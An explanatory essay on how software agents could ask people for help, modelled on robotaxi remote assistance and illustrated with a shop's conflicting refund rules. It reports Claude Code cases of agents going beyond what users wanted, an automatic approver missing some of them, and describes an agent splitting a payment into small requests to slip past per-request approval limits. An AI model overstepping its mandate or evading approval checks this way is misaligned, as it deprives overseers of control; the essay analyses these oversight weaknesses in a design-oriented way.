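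Even when the facts and the preference conflict, the agent has no right to choose on its own. If the head of subscriptions understands the likely complaints and still wants the 30-day rule, her answer stands as long as the shop has given her the authority to decide and the rule is lawful.

### What is known about real responders

Many tests of whether agents ask good questions do not use human responders. In Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench, a language model takes the person's place and returns stored correct answers.

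Trinh and colleagues used a simulated person so that results would be reproducible, which makes it easier to compare agents fairly. But this person never misreads the code, guesses, lacks authority or is unavailable, so the scores don't measure how accurately or quickly people answer.

Human mistakes would add up quickly in tasks like these. Suppose an agent asks a perfect question about each of four gaps, and a person answers each one correctly 90 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all four answers are correct is:

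0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66 percent

An agent with perfect judgment about when to ask would then fail a third of the tasks because of wrong answers. If people's answers were 99 percent accurate, it would fail about 4 percent. Actual human accuracy is unknown, but it could affect the results as much as the agent's skill does.

Anthropic reports that, in real use, Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. It warns of "approval fatigue," where people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. This is plausible, since anyone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may expect the next one to be harmless too.

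The 93 percent figure does not prove it, however. If seven of every 100 requests are harmful, a perfect approver would refuse exactly those seven. Someone who refused seven requests at random would have the same 93 percent approval rate, but would on average approve between six and seven of the harmful ones. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to know how often people approve requests they should have refused.

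Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to go beyond what the user wanted. Each was identified because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so at least some employees were paying attention. Anthropic does not say how many cases were found each way, and the collection would leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed. The automatic approver missed 17 percent of these cases. Anthropic considers it arguably worse than a person who carefully checks every action, but gives no comparable figure for people.

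The Austin advisor probably did not have approval fatigue in this sense, because the car asked about a fact and did not propose an action. But repetition could still lead an advisor to expect "No" if almost every bus that cars asked about had its signals off. Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its advisors see this question or what the usual answer is.

Expertise also seems to matter. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Anthropic calls a session a "verified success" if Claude both judged that the user had achieved their aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation.

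| Result | Novice users | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed with no code written after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement is from novice to intermediate users. A responder may therefore need a working knowledge of the task, but not necessarily more expertise than anyone else in the company.

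The relevant knowledge is often about the task's subject rather than programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a program must follow to reconcile accounts. Claude would rate that person as an expert on that task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and people in other jobs 29 percent. This suggests that the head of subscriptions could direct an agent well without reading the billing code, if she understands the refunds.

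But the study doesn't prove that expertise causes success. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have looked less expert because their sessions went badly. The results also cover whole sessions, including the original instructions, rather than individual answers to help requests.

The study also could not measure what happened after a session. A session would count as a verified success if the agent applied the 30-day rule to everyone, the tests passed and the head of subscriptions thanked the agent, even though the shop would find out about the 40 contracts later.

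### Checking an answer before acting on it

A car has sensors and driving rules with which to check an answer, but it also has to decide how certain it needs to be. Suppose that half of the school buses cars ask about have active signals, and that advisors answer correctly 99 percent of the time in either case. The probability that the signals are active even though the advisor said "No" is:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01, or 1 percent

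If illegally passing a bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should proceed only when the probability that passing is illegal is below about 0.1 percent. An advisor who is wrong 1 percent of the time is not reliable enough for the car to proceed on that answer alone.

The car could wait for the bus to leave or ask a second advisor. If two advisors made mistakes independently, the probability that both were wrong when they said "No" would fall to about 0.01 percent. But a badly worded question or a poor camera angle could mislead both of them, so their mistakes might not be independent. Asking the second advisor a differently worded question, such as whether a stop arm is out, would be better.

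A mistaken "Yes" is much less serious than a mistaken "No", since the car would only stay stopped longer. The car therefore doesn't need to check a "Yes" as carefully. The NTSB's account includes only one reply before the car drove on, and it is not publicly known what other checks the car made.

An agent usually has more time and more ways to check an answer. It can start by turning the answer into an example and asking the responder to confirm it. The question "A member who paid $240 in January and cancels at the end of April will get nothing. Is that right?" is harder to misunderstand than "Apply the 30-day rule?" The example could reveal that the responder had confused the two rules, but it would not reveal the company contracts if neither the responder nor the agent knew about them.

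Tests can catch programming errors, such as refunding one month too many, but they won't catch a wrong rule if the agent wrote them to match that rule.

A preview gives the responder something more concrete to judge. Suppose 500 members canceled annual plans last year with an average of $160 in unused months. The agent could apply both refund rules to those records and report that one would have cost the shop $80,000 and the other nothing. Seeing that total might change the finance director's decision. The preview still leaves out anything the records don't contain, such as how many members would complain or whether some have special contracts.

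An AI agent may be able to undo its changes. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, and Anthropic's automatic approval mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a separate safety check, partly because people can review those edits later. Deleting branches on a shared server is more dangerous because the user may not be able to get them back.

Reverting the code does not undo all of its effects. The shop could restore the old refund rule in minutes, but it would have to find every member who had received the wrong amount. It could pay those it had underpaid, but asking the others to return a refund would be harder. Some members who got nothing in April might already have told their friends not to subscribe.

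## Which parts of the robotaxi arrangement work for software agents

A company copying Waymo's help service for its software agents would need a shared pool of responders, fixed question types and a certificate for each type. It would also need agents that can wait safely and refuse bad advice, a record of every answer, and senior staff for hard cases. Each part works for robotaxis because of a condition that driving meets, but agent requests meet only some of these conditions.

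### What a shared pool depends on

Robotaxi companies can pool their remote staff because it rarely matters who answers: the car shows them the scene, and the same road rules apply to every car in the area. At Tesla, internal software assigns staff to cars, according to the company's letter to Markey. An AI agent's request can also go to a pool if the request itself, or a rulebook covering many similar requests, contains everything the responder needs. Requests for permission to run a project's tests usually meet this condition, but the refund question doesn't because its answer depends on the individual shop's preferences.

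Fixed question types depend on repetition. Waymo's cars give so many rides that an odd arrangement of cones in one city will probably appear in another, so it is worth designing a question and an answering tool for it. A shop might find two conflicting refund rules only once in ten years. It could still create a general form for conflicting rules that requires the agent to quote both rules and name the customers each one affects. The form would improve the question, but nobody in a pool of remote helpers would know the answer.

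Training also has to be worth the time, and Motional's program for new advisors takes about 60 days. A company might spend that long training someone who will approve thousands of payments, but not teaching a stranger the refund history of one shop. A certification test also needs questions with correct answers. An examiner can check whether a trainee noticed that a payment was over the limit, but has no correct answer for which refund rule the shop should want.

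### Waiting, refusing advice and keeping records

A car can wait for an answer because it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Most agents can pause even more easily. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents that other companies run on its models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude assessed each action separately, and a series of reversible changes can still leave a billing system half converted when the agent stops. An agent therefore needs planned stopping points, such as just before the cancel button goes live.

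To refuse advice, a system needs evidence that doesn't come from the adviser. According to Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, a car can ask again or stay where it is if its own sensors contradict the advice.

An agent can likewise refuse an answer if the password it is given fails or the payment exceeds a limit. It can also object to a refund rule that breaks a signed contract, but it has no such grounds for objecting to a rule that is merely stingy. If it refuses an answer because of a contract, it should show the responder the conflicting contract.

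Robotaxi companies keep records partly to avoid asking the same question again. Motional says staff-reviewed plans can become training data, which should reduce the need for help across the fleet. That works because its cars share the same software and drive on similar roads. A refund decision can help a shop's other software agents, but applying it at another shop would be a mistake. Answers about how a common programming tool behaves could be shared more widely.

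The record also has to show who answered. Interiano says Aurora links each session to the specialist's user ID, which helps the company investigate mistakes. For a software agent, the ID also shows whether the person who answered had the authority to decide.

Escalation is simplest when senior staff have both more knowledge and more authority than the people they take over from, as Waymo's Event Response Team does. In the shop, a senior engineer understands the billing code and the finance director has the authority to set the policy, but neither can do the other's job. If the refund question went only to more senior engineers, it would never reach the finance director.

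### Four requests and who could answer them

Suppose the shop's agents send four requests in one afternoon. The coding agent needs a password for a test account at the company that delivers the shop's email. A customer service agent asks for approval to refund $120 to a member the shop charged twice, and a written rule lets staff approve these refunds up to $200. The coding agent then asks whether a cancellation should take effect immediately or join a queue that the billing system processes overnight. Finally, it asks about the conflicting refund rules.

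| | Missing password | Double charge | Immediate or overnight | Conflicting refund rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed form fit? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only for the facts |
| Could training prepare a stranger? | Yes, given access rules | Yes | Only an experienced engineer | No |
| Can the agent wait safely? | Yes | Yes, though the member waits for the money | Yes, before release | Yes, while the button stays hidden |
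| Can the agent check the answer? | By logging in | Against the limit and payment records | Partly, with tests | Only against contracts and the law |
| Who should answer? | A trained stranger with permission | A trained stranger | A specialist | The task owner |

A stranger can supply the password only if the account's owner has agreed to it in advance. For example, the owner might set a rule that any agent working on the website can access test accounts for one day. The stranger then doesn't need to know what the agent is building. A request for the live account, which can email every member, would fall outside the rule and go to the owner.

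To judge the double charge, a responder only has to compare two payments and a limit, but the shop's software would have to total the agent's payments before it sent a request to the pool. Otherwise, an agent could split a $1,200 payment into ten requests for $120, and ten responders could each correctly approve one. A robotaxi advisor doesn't need a record of earlier requests, because the cones around one car have no bearing on the next car's request.

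Choosing between immediate and overnight cancellation takes an engineer who can read the billing code, but that engineer doesn't have to work for the shop. If the engineer notices that an overnight queue might charge some members for another month on the day they cancel, part of the question is for the head of subscriptions to decide.

The strongest reason to copy the robotaxi arrangement is that easy requests are common. In Anthropic's breakdown, requests for access or approval make up 23 percent of Claude Code's stops. A pool could take the ones that fall under written rules, and robotaxi companies have shown how to sort requests by difficulty. A pool of programmers could also handle some choices between approaches, such as which chart library to use. But some approvals concern database deletions that no stranger should judge, so 23 percent is not an estimate of what a pool could handle.

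Removing easy requests would also save less work than their number suggests. Suppose a task owner receives 100 requests, of which 23 take 20 seconds each and 77 take 15 minutes each. The 23 short requests take less than 8 minutes in total, while the others take more than 19 hours. Sending the short ones to a pool would remove almost a quarter of the interruptions but less than 1 percent of the handling time. This could still be worthwhile, because an agent would no longer wait overnight for someone to approve a $120 refund.

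### Finding out what is worth asking

Agents can make an open-ended question smaller before they send it. To do that, they have to work out which missing facts could change the result. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides for two vehicles. Each task leaves out facts that only a person, the operator, knows. The researchers calculated how much each fact matters with a measure called regret:

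regret = the lowest value, over all possible plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the regret is 0 and there is no need to ask. In the ride task, the fact that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, not 11:40, has a regret of 0.353. A similar fact about vehicle 2 has a regret of 0, because it doesn't change the best plan.

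The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret for vehicle 1's return time falls to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141.

The refund question is similar. If the finance director decides to refund unused months to everyone, it no longer matters which 40 companies negotiated such refunds, unless a contract promises more. Asking her first could save the legal staff from reading the contracts. If she prefers the 30-day rule, somebody has to read them.

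Current agents are poor at choosing what to ask. The three models that regularly asked questions in the test uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of similar facts that didn't. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.60 on its first plan when it had to ask, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start. The test was stricter than many workplaces, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. A manager might mention the early return if asked "Is there anything else I should know?", but the operator in the test would have told the agent nothing.

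### Rewriting the refund question

The coding agent originally asked whether members who cancel annual plans should get a refund for the unused months. After reading the code, the support team's old notes and the contracts, it could send the finance director this instead:

> The website and the support program apply different refund rules to canceled annual plans. Forty companies appear to have contracts that promise refunds for unused months. Their refunds will continue whichever rule you choose.
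>
> Which rule should apply to everyone else?
>
> **A. Refund the unused months.** This would have cost about $80,000 last year. The support team added the 30-day limit because people were buying discounted annual plans and canceling after two months, and that could start again.
>
> **B. Refund nothing after 30 days.** A member who paid $240 in January and cancels at the end of April would lose $160. Complaints may increase.
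>
> **C. Neither.** What is wrong with A and B?
>
> The cancel button will stay hidden until you answer. The code, notes and contracts are attached. Nobody has checked whether consumer law requires a refund.

The director now only has to choose which policy she prefers. What the contracts promise is a matter of fact, so that question goes to the legal staff. She can check the summary against the attached records.

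If she doesn't answer, the default is that the button stays hidden, just as the car stays stopped. The agent could instead have announced that it would apply the 30-day rule unless she objected by Friday. That kind of default is reasonable for the color of the button, which the shop can easily change later. For refunds, it would let a policy take effect just because a director was on vacation.

Option C asks for a reason because people often don't volunteer one. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the plan was wrong, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The participants weren't experts in the tasks, but they had the missing facts in front of them. A language model playing the operator without adjustments left out the fact only 7 percent of the time. An agent tested only on simulated people may therefore not be ready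 for someone who just replies "no."

When the director answers, the agent can save her name, the date, her reason and the customers the decision covers. If another agent later finds the same conflict in the shop's phone app, it can show her the earlier decision and ask whether it applies there too.

The time saved depends mainly on the contracts. The figures below are assumptions, with three minutes for each contract.

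| Work for people | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the two rules do | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Finding out why the 30-day limit exists | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Reading contracts | 120 minutes for all 40 | 30 minutes for a sample of 10 |
| Choosing a rule | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 160 minutes | 38 minutes |

If the director chooses to refund everyone, nobody has to read even the sample, and the total falls to 8 minutes.

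A better question can reduce how many times the agent has to wait for a reply, though it doesn't make her read her messages sooner. If each reply takes two hours and the original question leads to three exchanges, the agent waits six hours. With the rewritten question, it might wait two hours, which saves four, more than the shorter handling saves. If it also has to ask the legal staff, it might wait four hours, which saves two, about the same as the shorter handling.

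### What a narrower question can hide

The rewritten question gives the agent a lot of influence over the decision, because the agent chose which records to attach, how to describe the options and which consequences to mention. If it had left out why the support team introduced the 30-day limit, option A would have looked much better.

Checking a sample catches only some mistakes. Suppose the agent misread 4 of the 40 contracts. A lawyer who reads 10 of them at random has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, and a lawyer who reads only three has a 28 percent chance. Neither would discover a 41st contract that the agent never found. To look for one, the lawyer would have to search the contracts the agent left out, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

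The right option may also be missing, as it was in the original question for customers with their own contracts. Option C helps only if she realizes that A and B are both wrong.

Option menus may also affect how carefully people check the finished work. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions for each decision, and each question had two options, each with a benefit and a downside. Everyone then reviewed three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One involved a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

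| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it. They accepted 60 percent of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43 percent when it was elsewhere.

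This doesn't prove that the questions made people careless. The assistant based its recommendations on their answers, but for people who weren't asked any questions, the software picked preferences at random. The people who were asked therefore had less reason to request changes. Acceptance rose by about as much for correct recommendations as for faulty ones, which fits this explanation. But people also named the fault less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23 percent compared with 37 percent).

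The same thing could happen at the shop. The director might choose the 30-day rule, see it working on the finished cancel button, and not notice that the agent forgot the 40 contracts. It would be safer for someone who didn't answer the agent's question to test the button with an account from one of those companies.

Preparing the question takes work too. The agent may not have permission to open signed contracts, so it might have to request access before it can write a good question about refunds. It can also split a problem into too many questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents' results often stopped improving, or got worse, as they asked more questions, because the answers brought in irrelevant material. A company that advertises how long its agents work without help may also not want them to stop and ask.

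### Medical consultations and on-call engineers

Doctors have long asked specialists about patients the specialists never see. The specialist has to rely on the doctor's account of the problem, much as a person answering an agent's request relies on the agent's account. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, call an informal question like this a "curbside" and note that there is no consensus on how to do it well. Doctors usually learn how by watching colleagues.

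Such consultations can save a lot of time. *Transforming healthcare delivery* surveyed doctors and nurse practitioners after 608 phone consultations with specialists in 2022. The callers reported that 84 percent of the calls had made an in-person referral unnecessary, and that in most of the other cases the advice had improved the referral. These are the callers' own judgments, and they also chose which cases to discuss by phone. An agent that can't tell which questions suit a quick consultation might do much worse.

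A clear question may still come with too little information. *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on* reports 108 replies from specialists who advised distant clinicians. The question was clear in 92 percent of cases, but the specialists considered the information inadequate in 30 percent. They most often complained of missing clinical details, and a few said they knew too little about local circumstances. The director could have the same problem if the agent asked a clear question about a refund but left out the contracts.

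On-call doctors in hospitals also have to rely on a summary. *A Data Model for Teleconsultation in Managing High-Risk Pregnancies* describes residents, doctors still in training, who phone an on-call physician when no specialist is present. They pass on only the main points, in no standard format, which can lead to worse decisions, according to the paper. A fixed form might help even though every patient is different. An agent could use one for the facts behind a question, even if the question is new.

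Pictures don't entirely solve the problem. *eConsultation in Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery* compared how often doctors agreed when they examined patients in person and when they looked at photographs.

| What the doctors judged | Agreement in person | Agreement from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the wound was infected | 89% | 89% |
| Whether it contained dead tissue | 95% | 84% |
| Whether fluid was draining from it | 79% | 100% |
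| Whether the patient needed to be in the hospital | 84% | 68% |
| Whether the patient needed intravenous antibiotics | 84% | 53% |

The study concludes that remote consultation is accurate for selected patients, but its agreement figures are all multiples of one nineteenth, so they probably come from only 19 cases. In that small sample, agreement was higher on what doctors could see than on what to do about it. This is a problem for answering agents' questions the way robotaxi advisors answer cars. Even a shared picture may not be enough to choose a treatment, and most agent questions don't come with a picture.

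The result for draining fluid also suggests that asking a second person may not catch a mistake. The doctors who looked at photographs agreed with one another every time, but they matched the doctors at the bedside only 47 percent of the time. Two responders who read the same misleading summary could likewise agree on the wrong refund rule.

Medical consultation is a good model for the choice between immediate and overnight cancellation, where the agent needs expertise it lacks. It fits the refund conflict less well, because a consulting specialist gives advice and the treating doctor decides with the patient whether to follow it. The finance director's answer is binding, even though she may know less about the billing system than the agent does.

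On-call engineering is probably the closest precedent for technical requests, though this judgment is based on how the job is organized, not on measured results. An on-call engineer typically gets an alert when a company's software fails, follows written instructions for known problems, and calls a colleague who knows the system better if the instructions don't work. The engineer knows the company, unlike a robotaxi advisor, and can usually open the original records instead of relying on a summary as a doctor on the phone does.

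A company could set up a similar rota for its agents. The engineer on duty could provide test passwords, choose between software designs and notice when a technical question is really about policy. But on-call engineers mostly get broken systems working again, and the refund question is about setting the shop's future policy. If it arrives at 2 a.m., the engineer can keep the cancel button hidden and leave the decision to the finance director in the morning.
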